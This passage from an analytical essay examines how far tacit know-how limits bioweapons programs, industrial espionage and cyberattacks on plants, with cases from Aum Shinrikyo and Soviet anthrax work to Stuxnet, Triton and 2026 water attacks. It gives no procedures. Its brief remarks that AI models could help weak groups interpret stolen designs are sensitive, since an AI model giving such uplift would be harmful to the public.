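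Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security, investigated how analysts inside and outside the US government reached such conclusions. Her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* draws on interviews with people in the intelligence community. Its cases include the Soviet anthrax work, two experiments in building genetic material from scratch, and the mobile weapons laboratories that American officials wrongly believed Iraq had, according to Georgia Tech's *Kathleen M. Vogel, "Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?"*. Patel, who heard Vogel speak in 2013, reported her finding that analysts took a narrowly technical view. They concentrated on written knowledge and forgot the tacit knowledge that users would also need.

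The mistake is easy to make because analysts can count published papers and purchased machines but can't see a team's experience in satellite images. It may also come from work on nuclear weapons, where watching for the special material that every bomb needs works fairly well. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that analysts applied this method to biology, where the materials have many innocent uses, and concluded that bioweapons must be easy to make.

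Vogel also documented how a skill can fail to transfer between civilian laboratories that have no reason for secrecy. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts one of her examples in the interview with Hear This Idea. A researcher from Belgium spent about a year at a New York laboratory learning a single step of a virus experiment, one that students learn at university. He could do it by the end of his stay, but he couldn't repeat it after he went home, and his colleagues could only guess why.

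Experts can misjudge the difficulty of their own work too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked former Soviet and American weapons scientists whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and they first said it would be easy. When she asked them to go through the work stage by stage, they kept thinking of more things the terrorists would need to know, and one eventually conceded that it was not so simple. Her questions may have nudged them toward that answer, but people who have done a job for decades tend to forget how long it took them to learn it.

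Overestimating how easy biological weapons are to make did harm. A deputy leader of al-Qaeda wrote that his organization became interested in them because its enemies kept saying that anyone could easily make them. Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, suspected after his own attempts failed that the American warnings were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

### Rival explanations

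Aum's very poor leadership could also explain its failure. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and a capricious leader. Members were fascinated by plasma guns, and several traveled to Serbia to research machines that would cause earthquakes. Bleek thinks bungling contributed about as much to the biological program's failure as the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might be more competent. He also calls the failure "over determined", since the cult would have faced another obstacle after overcoming the first. With so many obstacles, we can't tell whether a lack of skill alone would have stopped it.

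Haste and bad luck also played some part in Aum's failure. The cult tried its first biological attacks within months of losing the election, and it lost more than a year to arrests for an unrelated crime. But any illegal program runs that risk, and Aum kept returning to biological weapons despite accidents and repeated failures. Danzig and colleagues take this as a warning that a persistent group may eventually succeed.

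Jacques Hymans, another reviewer in Eden and colleagues, suggests that the Soviet program did better than Iraq's because it was so large and fragmented that its scientists could escape some of Moscow's interference, while Iraq's scientists could not escape Saddam Hussein's. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that the secret police and the Communist Party were present in every Soviet facility, and that South Africa's program had complete freedom from political control, which its director used to enrich himself. Hymans points out that the South African program did succeed at its main task, supplying weapons for assassinations.

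This dispute is hard to settle because her theory has so many parts. She lists three influences inside a program, such as its style of management, and five outside it, such as foreign help and the priority leaders give it. Five programs are too few to separate the effects of eight influences. Her influences also include poor leadership and internal politics, so the failure of a badly led program supports both her theory and its rivals. Montgomery argues that the Soviet program was so badly run that its failure with engineered microbes gives little evidence of what a well-run program could do.

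### Programs and attacks that succeeded

The Soviet Union and the United States both succeeded by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's definition, since each designed biological bombs and tested them in the open air. The American program lasted almost three decades and never gave the armed forces a weapon that suited their needs, but it overcame the lack of know-how. As with the British atomic bomb, a state with enough time and money acquired the know-how after a long delay.

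Even the flawed programs were dangerous. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk. Hymans thinks it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing toward the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers, correctly, that the leak was an accident and the material was still under development, so it wasn't a weapon. But it was still dangerous to the people downwind. An army wants a weapon that works predictably and spares its own troops, and a program can fail by that standard and still do a great deal of harm.

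Less ambitious attackers needed far less knowledge. In 1984, followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made hundreds of people in Oregon ill with salmonella, using what one reviewer calls a primitive program. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley leaves this attack out of her study because it was meant to contaminate a small area, not to cause mass casualties. Those two goals differ much as disrupting a water supply for a day differs from wrecking the plant.

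The anthrax letters of 2001 challenge her account more seriously. Someone mailed anthrax to news organizations and the US Congress, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory for defense against biological weapons. He died in 2008, before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attack supports the claim that skill matters, because Ivins had spent decades acquiring it. But it also suggests that one person with the right skills and a well-equipped workplace can kill without a team, at least on a small scale. He wouldn't have needed to build a covert organization, because his legitimate job already gave him colleagues, training and materials. The nearest equivalent at a power station or a waterworks would be a member of its own staff.

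### What carries over to infrastructure

Like these programs, an attack on a plant's control system may require several kinds of expertise. Few people combine knowledge of the process and the site with skill at breaking into networks, and attackers who need secrecy will hesitate to recruit the missing expert. A hacktivist group that approaches a water engineer, for example, has to reveal its plans to someone who may report them.

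The comparison with bioweapons weakens because software can be copied exactly. If a skilled team writes a program that can damage one plant, someone who obtains the file may be able to run it against that plant without learning what the team knew. Microbes are sensitive to handling and to their surroundings, which is partly why the Stepnogorsk factory needed its visitors even though it had samples and full instructions.

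Physical plants differ even when they share a design. Attackers who reuse software that worked at one waterworks against another face a problem like that of the Stepnogorsk staff, who had a proven design but still had to adapt it to their site.

Secrecy probably hinders a state's hackers less than it hindered Aum or the Soviet institutes. The hackers have no reason to fear their own police, and their managers can let them talk to one another, as the scientists at Los Alamos did, though they can't consult the plant's operators.

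AI might weaken the paradox of secrecy for smaller groups, since they could ask a model questions without recruiting anyone, although the company that runs the model may be watching for such questions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that this would help people who know little about a subject, because they can't tell when an answer is wrong. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarizes the work of Brent and McKelvey, who reject the assumption that tacit knowledge is a reliable barrier. Researchers have begun to test this in trials with novices.

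Attackers may also look for an easier weapon if the first is difficult. Philip Egert, a third reviewer in Eden and colleagues, asks why a terrorist group that had seized a dam would spend years on a biological weapon that might never work when it could use explosives. The same question applies to cyberattacks on any plant that an attacker could damage more easily in person.

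## Industrial espionage: when stolen designs worked and when they did not

Successful thefts of designs help to show how much protection secrecy gives, because a theft removes the secrecy and leaves the other obstacles in place. If secrecy was the main obstacle, the thieves should have had a working product soon afterward. Some did, but others held good designs for years and produced little from them.

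### The Soviet bomb and the Soviet bomber

According to The New York Review of Books, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project, had detailed information about Los Alamos by the summer of 1945 from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash program and told Kurchatov he could have anything he asked for. The Soviet Union exploded a copy of the Nagasaki bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and nine days after Stalin signed the order.

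Kurchatov and his colleagues had planned on two and a half years. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, attributes the extra eighteen months to problems with the reactor that made the plutonium. Drawings of the bomb would have been little help with those. Dennis also emphasizes that, even with the stolen plans, the Soviet Union still had to build an entire nuclear industry. He thinks its scientists also had to reinvent the Americans' tacit knowledge, though, as MacKenzie and Spinardi warned, the dates alone can't show that.

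Dennis points out that Britain had Fuchs himself, while the Soviet Union had only the documents he passed on. The Soviet Union still tested its first bomb three years before Britain did, presumably because it spent far more.

Secrecy also made the stolen material harder to use. Kurchatov couldn't tell his colleagues about the spying, so he proposed promising lines of research and raised ideas in meetings and seminars, and they did the research themselves. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) takes this account from the historian David Holloway. This must have slowed the work, although physicists who had worked a result out for themselves probably understood it better than if they had copied it. For much of the war, Soviet leaders also knew a good deal about the American project but felt no urgency, which one KGB officer blamed on the doubts of Stalin's security chief, Lavrenty Beria.

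Soviet engineers copied the American B-29 bomber from complete aircraft they could take apart, after several developed trouble on missions over Japan and landed on Soviet territory. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in 1947, less than three years after the first landing. The Soviet Union later copied an American air-to-air missile the same way, after one hit a Chinese fighter without exploding. Engineers can learn from a complete machine what drawings leave unclear, as visitors to a working laser did. But Weapons and Warfare notes that a copier must understand the engineering principles and have factories that can make the parts. The Soviet Union had been building aircraft in large numbers throughout the war.

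### Wind-turbine software

American Superconductor (AMSC) made software that regulates the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. One of its customers was Sinovel, a Chinese turbine manufacturer. According to *Three Lessons from the Conviction of Sinovel Wind Group* (2018), an account of the case by the law firm Duane Morris, the two companies had worked together since 2005, and by March 2011 Sinovel had agreed to buy more than $800 million of AMSC's products and services.

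Sinovel stole the software instead. Two of its managers persuaded the head of automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary to join Sinovel and secretly download the source code, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*. Sinovel put software compiled from that code into several turbines in Massachusetts. The department doesn't date those installations, but it charged Sinovel in June 2013, so the stolen software was probably running within about two years of the theft. AMSC lost more than $1 billion in share value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. After its conviction in 2018, Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, according to the department's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*.

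Of these cases, this one is the best evidence that secrecy can be the main barrier. Sinovel lacked only the code, which AMSC had withheld. It already built the turbines, had years of experience with AMSC's products, and was hiring an engineer with inside knowledge of the software.

### What East Germany gained from its spies

Famous thefts are a poor guide to whether espionage usually works, because people remember the spectacular ones. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) measured the effect of espionage across a whole economy. East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical information its informants sent from the West, which survived the end of the Cold War by luck. Glitz and Meyersson used the database's keywords to assign 151,627 items to 16 industrial sectors (American Economic Association,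 *Stealing trade secrets*, 2020).

Glitz and Meyersson compared this flow of information with total factor productivity, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and equipment. For each sector, they counted the items of information that arrived over three years, relative to the sector's output, and checked whether East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany narrowed over the next three. They allowed for patenting on both sides and for the sector's initial productivity gap. In their 2017 working paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of information was associated with a narrowing of about seven percentage points in the logarithm of the gap.

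This correlation could be misleading, because the Stasi might have sent its spies into industries that it expected to catch up anyway, or informants might have found more to steal where West German firms were inventing more. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only differences that arose from where informants already were in 1970, before the Stasi's later priorities could have influenced their placement. They also used the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps often because they had retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the main analysis. The stolen information showed no such relationship with productivity in 18 other developed countries, which had not received it.

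"Industrial Espionage and Productivity" concludes that without espionage East German productivity, relative to West German, would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's summary puts the benefit at about 10 billion euros a year. An earlier working paper version estimated an effect only about half as large, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Even with the spying, West German industry was nearly three times as productive as East German industry in 1989.

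Computers and electronics were the Stasi's main target and accounted for about 100,000 of the items. In 1986, the manufacturer Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants had delivered several of these by 1988. The productivity gap in electronics still widened, but Glitz and Meyersson estimate that it would have widened much more without the thefts.

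The benefit was greatest in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level. The economists found no clear effect in the quarter of cases with the largest gaps. Relatively few items produced most of the gain. Stasi evaluators rated less than 3 percent of the items they graded as "very valuable", and those had by far the largest estimated effect. The grades aren't fully reliable, though, because items rated as low value also seemed to help, while those rated "valuable" did not.

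Espionage also displaced some of East Germany's own research, since sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis had judged the program a failure, partly because secret work clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson agree that the program harmed domestic research but still find a net gain.

### Jet fighters and centrifuges

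*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) compares two rising powers to argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to match American stealth fighters, even though it had access to foreign investment and trade and used espionage heavily.

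Their explanation is complexity. A modern aircraft contains hundreds of thousands of components, and the know-how for making them work together is spread across many people. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli said that stolen designs may be out of date or leave out how to make the materials. He said China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, but its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests and its engineers couldn't work out why.

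Software adds to the difficulty because a country writing its own has to find the defects in it. Gilli and Gilli, in War on the Rocks' *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, give an example of 5.9 defects per thousand lines of code. That is 5,900 per million lines, and a fighter's software has several million. Sinovel avoided the work of finding defects by running AMSC's program on the kind of turbine the program was written for.

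Two cases from different centuries differ in much more than complexity. Equaling the best American fighter is also a demanding test, and a country can fail it and still benefit greatly from what it steals. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, 2014 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, attributed better Chinese weapons to improved manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some of it obtained through espionage. It also described China's own applied research as too weak to build modern weapons, except in a few areas such as missiles.

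Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, have a very different history. The best-known theft was by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment partnership. He left in 1976 with stolen designs and a list of 100 companies that supplied parts and materials. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, suspects the list was more useful than the designs. Within four years of his return to Pakistan, Khan had made enough progress for the country's president to rename his laboratory after him. Pakistan acquired the designs, the supplier list and an experienced employee together, so his success doesn't show which of them it needed.

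Other transfers involving Pakistan achieved less. Dennis cites news reports that China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two, but he thinks this barely sped up its program. Khan later promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, and the full system seems never to have arrived.

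In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, concluded that nearly any state could now make a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. Fourteen countries had done so with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", as Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes him. He had studied the history of 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. If he is right, engineers could work out the necessary skills for themselves, and Khan's theft saved Pakistan time on a centrifuge it might have built anyway.

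Kemp's interviewees may have underestimated the difficulty, as the former weapons scientists in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews did at first. But Kemp also cites formerly secret studies by the American and British governments, and it is hard to explain how so many countries succeeded if the task was beyond most of them. He still thinks export controls have some use, especially for limiting the spread of more advanced centrifuges.

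He and the Gillis disagree less than their titles suggest. A basic centrifuge is an old design that only has to be good enough, and most countries' general engineering ability has improved greatly since the 1960s. A fighter jet has to compete with other fighters that keep improving. Infrastructure is more like the centrifuge, because waterworks and power stations keep equipment for decades while knowledge of it spreads, although knowledge of a particular site doesn't spread in the same way.

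### Absorptive capacity

Economists use the term *absorptive capacity* for a receiver's ability to recognize useful outside knowledge and apply it. The idea is usually traced to 1989 work by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal. It covers tacit knowledge, trained engineers, suitable factories and managers who act on what they are told, all of which a country can lack even if it has the complete drawings of a machine.

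Absorptive capacity, the receiver's ability to use what it obtains, explains the differences among these thefts better than secrecy does, because secrecy had failed in every case. Sinovel and the Soviet aircraft industry were already making similar products, while Libya was not. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the hard part for a state today is knowing how to run a research and development program, and that their own institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) likewise argues that foreign innovations are hard to absorb without the tacit knowledge found where they were developed.

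The explanation is circular if the only evidence that a receiver had the capacity to use a stolen design is that it succeeded. Glitz and Meyersson avoid this by measuring each sector's productivity gap beforehand. The gap is a rough measure of capacity, because a sector may lag because it lacks investment rather than skill, but their result is still the strongest evidence here. Studies of ordinary research spending tend to find the opposite, with larger gains in the industries furthest behind, so espionage seems to depend unusually heavily on what the receiver can already do.

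These cases don't show that secrecy is unimportant, because a list of successful thefts leaves out the secrets that nobody managed to steal, and we can't tell what thieves would have done with those. Secrecy probably protects most against someone who could use the information at once, as Sinovel could. Keeping a power station's drawings from a foreign state with its own power engineers therefore matters more than keeping them from a few hacktivists who couldn't interpret them.

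AI could make stolen designs more useful to weaker groups if it improves their ability to understand and apply them. The Stasi had a department to evaluate incoming material, and only a small share of that material turned out to be very useful. AI models are good at sorting and explaining large numbers of documents. A model that did this for a group with no engineers would make stolen documents more dangerous, even if it supplied no hands-on skill and added no facts.

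### Building a machine and breaking one

All of these thieves wanted something that worked, but sabotage may take much less knowledge. Gilli and Gilli argue that a tiny mistake in one part of a modern weapon can be catastrophic, so a copier has to get nearly everything right, whereas a saboteur needs only one serious fault. Drawings too incomplete to build from might still help a saboteur cause one.

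Dennis suggests that outsiders could have ruined a Libyan weapons program based on copied designs by tampering with the equipment Khan was selling. The buyers would have needed every part to work and might not have had the skill to notice a faulty one.

A fighter is an extreme example, though, because it operates in demanding conditions. A waterworks has spare pumps and staff who can step in, so a single fault may do little harm. To do lasting damage there, a saboteur needs some of a builder's process knowledge, plus site knowledge that the builder of a new plant would not need.

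Timing can also make sabotage harder. The Soviet bomb was eighteen months late and still gave Stalin what he wanted. But an attacker who wants a power station to fail during a particular week of a war needs access that still works that week and knowledge of what state the plant will be in.

Stolen information also goes out of date. A saboteur's target belongs to someone else, who may replace a pump or rearrange the pipes without the saboteur finding out. Sinovel didn't have this problem with AMSC's stolen software, which kept working because Sinovel controlled the turbines it ran on and AMSC couldn't take it back.

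## Cyberattacks on machinery and what the attackers knew

Investigators usually find out what a cyberattack did to a plant, but they rarely get to ask the attackers what they knew, so they have to infer it from the damage and the software left behind. This is risky because attackers tend to look more knowledgeable when their attack worked than when it failed.

*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) argues that attackers need both a hacker's skill and an industrial engineer's knowledge. People in the industry call a nearly complete understanding of the target's system *process comprehension*. It combines knowledge of the process with knowledge of the site. Attackers have spent as long as seven months on a target before striking.

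### Sabotage with a state's resources

Fast16, the oldest known sabotage software of this kind, took some of the rarest knowledge to write. Its core components date from 2005, and researchers at the security company SentinelOne described it in 2026. It put small errors into the results of engineering simulations and never touched machinery. Symantec, another security company, found that it corrupted simulations of the kind used to design a nuclear bomb. The target appears to have been Iran's nuclear program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet*. SecurityWeek quotes SentinelOne's researchers as saying that such errors could have slowed a research program or even contributed to catastrophic damage.

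The software also spread to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's machine would have gotten the same wrong answer. The attackers evidently knew both how bombs explode and how engineers check their work.

Nobody has shown publicly what fast16 achieved. Kaspersky ICS CERT thinks someone used it, because its developers kept adapting it to other versions of the simulation software. Weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that somebody always has to judge which computer results to believe. A designer with that judgment might have noticed something odd. But a new weapons program that couldn't test real bombs would have depended more on its computers.

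Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, made centrifuges fail at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not acknowledged it. Its developers reportedly tested it on many of the machines used in enrichment. Cary and Cebul consider such testing the most laborious but surest way to prepare an attack. Iran's centrifuges descended from a design that A. Q. Khan had stolen from Urenco, so other governments could study that type of machine.

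Hemsley and Fisher report that some people believe Stuxnet damaged up to a fifth of Iran's centrifuges. Iran went on enriching uranium, so the attack delayed the program at most.

Stuxnet's developers used their knowledge of the Natanz site to write software that worked against the exact equipment there. It also infected computers in other countries, including the United States, but it shut itself down wherever it didn't find that equipment, so it was harmless almost everywhere else. Someone who obtained a copy could learn from it but couldn't use it unmodified against another factory.

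Russian military hackers caused a short blackout in Kyiv in December 2016, using software that researchers call CRASHOVERRIDE. Cary and Cebul describe the blackout as the first known to be caused by code. The hackers had prepared by attacking Ukraine's grid a year earlier, when staff restored the power by hand. Parts of the new software relied on information from that attack. The hackers still had gaps in their knowledge of the network, which they filled with guesses and automated searching.

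The attackers also tried to interfere with the grid's protection equipment, but they failed and caused no lasting damage. They were probably hoping to cause some, since attackers who wanted only a blackout would have had little reason to interfere with that equipment.

In 2017, the Triton attack targeted the safety system of an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This system is a separate set of controllers that shuts down the process when conditions become dangerous. The US government later blamed a Russian state research institute. A mistake in the attackers' software triggered the safety system, which stopped the plant and drew attention to the intrusion. The plant suffered no lasting damage. Cary and Cebul think the attackers could have caused lasting damage if they had not made the mistake, though nobody outside the group knows whether they meant to do so immediately or keep the option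 for later. The same safety device was in use at 18,000 other locations, but the attackers would have had to modify their software for each new target.

Hemsley and Fisher conclude from Stuxnet that a well-financed, sophisticated attacker can probably attack any system it chooses. The Ukrainian and Saudi cases suggest that such an attacker can still fall short of its aim. Both groups had a government's resources and had reached the right systems. The Saudi attack reportedly fell short because of a programming error, which a better understanding of oil and gas processing might not have prevented.

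Of these attacks, only Stuxnet is reported to have been tested on real machines beforehand. Testing would have given its developers the kind of feedback that laser builders got every time they switched on their lasers. In 2020, Cary and Cebul expected machine learning to reduce failures among the most advanced groups but to do little for weaker ones.

### An insider at Maroochy Shire

One man without government backing did more harm to his target than the hackers in Kyiv or Saudi Arabia did to theirs. In March 2000, pumps in the new sewage system of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, began to work incorrectly, and alarms failed to alert the engineers. An engineer monitoring the system's signals realized that somebody was interfering on purpose, and the utility hired private investigators.

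Investigators found Vitek Boden, who had worked for the contractor that installed the control system. Police ran his car off the road and found specialized control equipment and a laptop with the software for running the sewage system. The judge concluded that Boden wanted revenge because the council had refused him a job.

Over about three months, Boden interfered with around 150 pumping stations and released untreated sewage into parks and waterways. Hemsley and Fisher give the size of the spill as more than 265,000 gallons (about a million liters) in their timeline, but as "millions of gallons" in their text.

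Boden's former work gave him much of the knowledge that outsiders spend months trying to get, as Bruce Ivins's job would have done if the FBI was right that he sent the anthrax letters. Boden also had the equipment, and he could keep trying for weeks, which few attackers can. He needed little understanding of the process, since someone without an engineering degree can foresee what happens when sewage pumps stop. The case is good evidence that insiders are dangerous, but weaker evidence about the effect of knowledge alone, because Boden had so many other advantages. Robert Stringfellow, the engineer responsible for the system at the time, concluded that protecting against insiders is very difficult.

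### Refrigeration at a food plant and in supermarkets

In the spring of 2026, the security company Profero reported that attackers had sabotaged industrial refrigeration in Israel. It attributed the attacks to Cyber Isnaad Front, which presents itself as a hacktivist group. Profero believes the Iranian state directs the group. In one incident, the attackers changed the refrigeration controls, which would have damaged the products, but employees noticed in time. In another, they destroyed compressors at a food producer, and refrigerant escaped into the air. The repair took most of a week because the replacement compressors differed from the originals, and engineers had to rework much of the system to fit them.

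Kaspersky ICS CERT was surprised by how well the attackers understood the design of modern refrigeration systems and their safety weaknesses. It isn't publicly known how they learned this, but one trained refrigeration engineer might have been enough. The same group failed to spoil the products in the other incident, but that outcome depended on whether somebody at the plant was paying attention and had no obvious connection to engineering.

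A few months later, other attackers did a great deal of harm through refrigeration with much less engineering. One night in October 2026, they made refrigerators defrost at hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling fresh food. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) cites a count by the broadcaster BFMTV of about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores. The reported losses were in groceries rather than machinery. Defrosting is a normal function of the units, and its effect on food is common knowledge.

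BFMTV also reported that the controllers came from a single manufacturer, which probably explains how the attackers reached so many stores at once. Cary and Cebul think attacks are hard to repeat because each plant is different, but they make an exception for ready-made kits, such as those that control swimming pools. Supermarket refrigeration seems more like a swimming pool than a refinery in this respect. An attacker needs little knowledge of any one building when owners install the same equipment in the same way.

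### A water weapon that didn't work

In 2026 the security company Darktrace described ZionSiphon, software intended to sabotage Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. Its developers made a mistake that caused it to delete itself instead of attacking, and they had not finished the parts meant to affect machinery. No plant has reported any harm from it.

Specialists who examined ZionSiphon disagree about what its developers understood. Help Net Security takes the unfinished parts as a sign that they didn't know the machinery. DomainTools' *ZionSiphon OT Malware First Attempts?* credits them with some understanding of how to disrupt water treatment, though it agrees that the software could not have done so. It also raises the possibility that ZionSiphon was a psychological operation. If the developers wanted to frighten Israelis, the software didn't have to work, and we could infer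 little about their abilities from its poor quality.

An ordinary programming error disabled ZionSiphon, and another exposed the attackers in Saudi Arabia. The group in Saudi Arabia had a state's resources and ZionSiphon's developers apparently had far fewer, but neither error had much to do with knowledge of the physical process. Software that has to run correctly the first time, on equipment its developers can't reach, is hard to write however much they know about water or oil.

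### The American water systems

The campaign against American controllers in 2026 needed even less ingenuity at the start. The FBI, CISA and other US agencies warned in April that attackers affiliated with Iran had been getting into controllers at water, energy and government sites since at least March. The owners had left the controllers reachable from the internet, so the attackers didn't need a software flaw. Some victims may also have had one, because one manufacturer repeated a warning in March about an older flaw in its products, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US* (2026).

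The attackers falsified what operators saw on their screens, and the agencies reported disrupted operations and financial losses. The attackers also copied files that hold a controller's program. This may matter more in the long run, because such a file describes how one particular plant works, so an attacker who started with no knowledge of the site can learn about it from the file.

The wave of attacks in July caused more disruption. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. Clayton County, Georgia, restored service within a few hours but told residents to boil their water until tests showed that it was safe. The town of Braham, Minnesota, restarted its treatment plant after about 90 minutes, and residents used water from the town's water tower in the meantime, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The tower would have supplied them for a while even if the attackers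 had been experts in water treatment.

It isn't clear whether one group carried out all the July attacks or whether Iran's leaders ordered them. A group called APT Iran claimed the Minnesota attacks and said it had worked with CyberAv3ngers, which put slogans on operators' screens in 2023. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 36 attacks in Minnesota and nine in Michigan, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026). This clustering suggests that the attackers worked through similar exposed systems in a few places rather than choosing the plants where damage would be worst.

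The attackers may not have wanted to wreck anything. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* argues that the intended effect was psychological and that middle-ranking operators may have acted on their own. Ryan Whelan, head of cyber intelligence at the consulting firm Accenture, also thinks the attackers aimed partly to cause fear. If so, they got roughly what they wanted, and the modest physical effects are poor evidence that they lacked know-how.

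### Stopping a plant without understanding it

The best-known interruption of American infrastructure by a cyberattack required no knowledge of how the machinery worked. In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide used ransomware against the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Investigators found no sign that the group had reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline as a precaution and kept it closed for about five days. Drivers lined up at gas stations, and several states declared emergencies. The company paid DarkSide about $4.4 million, and the group said it had wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society.

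Ransomware also stopped sugar milling at Mackay Sugar in Australia in June 2026. Growers had to stop harvesting because the mills could not take their cane. The company found that an intruder had been in parts of its office IT, and restarting all three mills took about two weeks, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT.

In 2014, spying software known as Havex reportedly caused an emergency shutdown at an industrial plant by accident while gathering information about its network. The shutdown exposed the spies, much as the attackers in Saudi Arabia exposed themselves in 2017.

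In April 2026 a student in Taiwan stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes by sending a false alarm over the railway's radio system. The student needed some secret information, part of which came from an accomplice. The railway had apparently not changed this information in 19 years.

The brakes on those trains worked as they should. Engineers design trains and many kinds of industrial equipment to stop when something may be wrong, because stopping is usually safest. An attacker can therefore interrupt service by producing a plausible sign of trouble, which is enough to make the equipment stop or a cautious manager shut it down. The same design makes it harder to turn an interruption into a wreck. But even a crude attack can be dangerous if it interrupts a service such as drinking water or hospital power for long.

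### How far know-how explains the difference

Help Net Security makes the boldest claim for the importance of know-how. It looked at the few attacks that reached machinery in Kaspersky ICS CERT's roundup for the second quarter of 2026. It concluded that the attacks were distinguished by whether the attacker understood the equipment well enough to break it, and that this explains why most attempts over 20 years were only nuisances.

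Kaspersky ICS CERT's analysts contrast the expertise behind fast16 with the clumsiness of most current attempts, but they also point out that the organizations that suffered most had neglected the security of their control systems. Elsewhere, Kaspersky has written that attackers are realizing that going after industrial OT is "not rocket science". These statements are consistent if attackers can easily reach the equipment but struggle to wreck it. Even so, know-how would be only part of the explanation for how much damage attacks do.

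Help Net Security's main comparison, between the Israeli food plant and ZionSiphon, is a poor test because the attackers controlled the food plant's equipment, while nobody has reported that ZionSiphon ever reached a plant. The Israeli and French refrigeration attacks make a better pair, since the attackers could control the cooling in both. In the Israeli attack, they showed engineering knowledge and destroyed compressors. The attackers in the French case showed little such knowledge and spoiled food, but they may not have wanted to break compressors.

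These two attacks also show that damage to machinery is a poor measure of harm. The French attack affected hundreds of stores, while the Israeli one affected a single producer. No one has shown that Colonial Pipeline's attackers knew anything about pipelines, yet they disrupted fuel supplies across much of the US East Coast. An attacker's know-how is a better guide to whether they can break equipment than to whether they can do serious harm.

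Attackers with very little training have also hurt people. Kaspersky ICS CERT describes a 14-year-old schoolboy who derailed trams in the Polish city of Łódź in 2008, injuring passengers. He had reportedly studied the trams and their tracks for a long time, so he had some knowledge of the site, but he had gained it as an ordinary resident. When a process is as visible and simple as a tramway, a determined child may be able to learn enough to attack it.

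#### Attacks that nobody sees

Attackers are probably more skilled than the record suggests. Those who want publicity announce themselves, and careless ones leave their software where researchers find it, but the most skilled try to make sabotage look like ordinary failure. Researchers took 21 years to describe fast16, and Kaspersky ICS CERT wonders how many similar tools are still in use.

Hidden attacks by experts would mean that damage is more common than it seems, but they would be consistent with the know-how explanation, which predicts that experts can do damage. Hidden damage by amateurs would be a more serious problem for the explanation. Amateurs are less able to disguise their attacks, but the owner of a damaged plant may keep an attack secret.

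Governments and companies have reasons to stay silent about cyberattacks. Hemsley and Fisher list a 2014 cyberattack that caused massive damage at a German steel mill, and the German authorities who disclosed it never named the mill. In March 2026 Iran's energy minister said that a cyberattack had damaged water and electricity facilities, and blamed the United States and Israel. Iran rarely admits that cyberattacks have any impact, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The minister's wartime accusation needs independent support, but it shows how a capable state could carry out a destructive attack with almost no public detail about the damage or the preparation.

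#### Equipment that limits the damage

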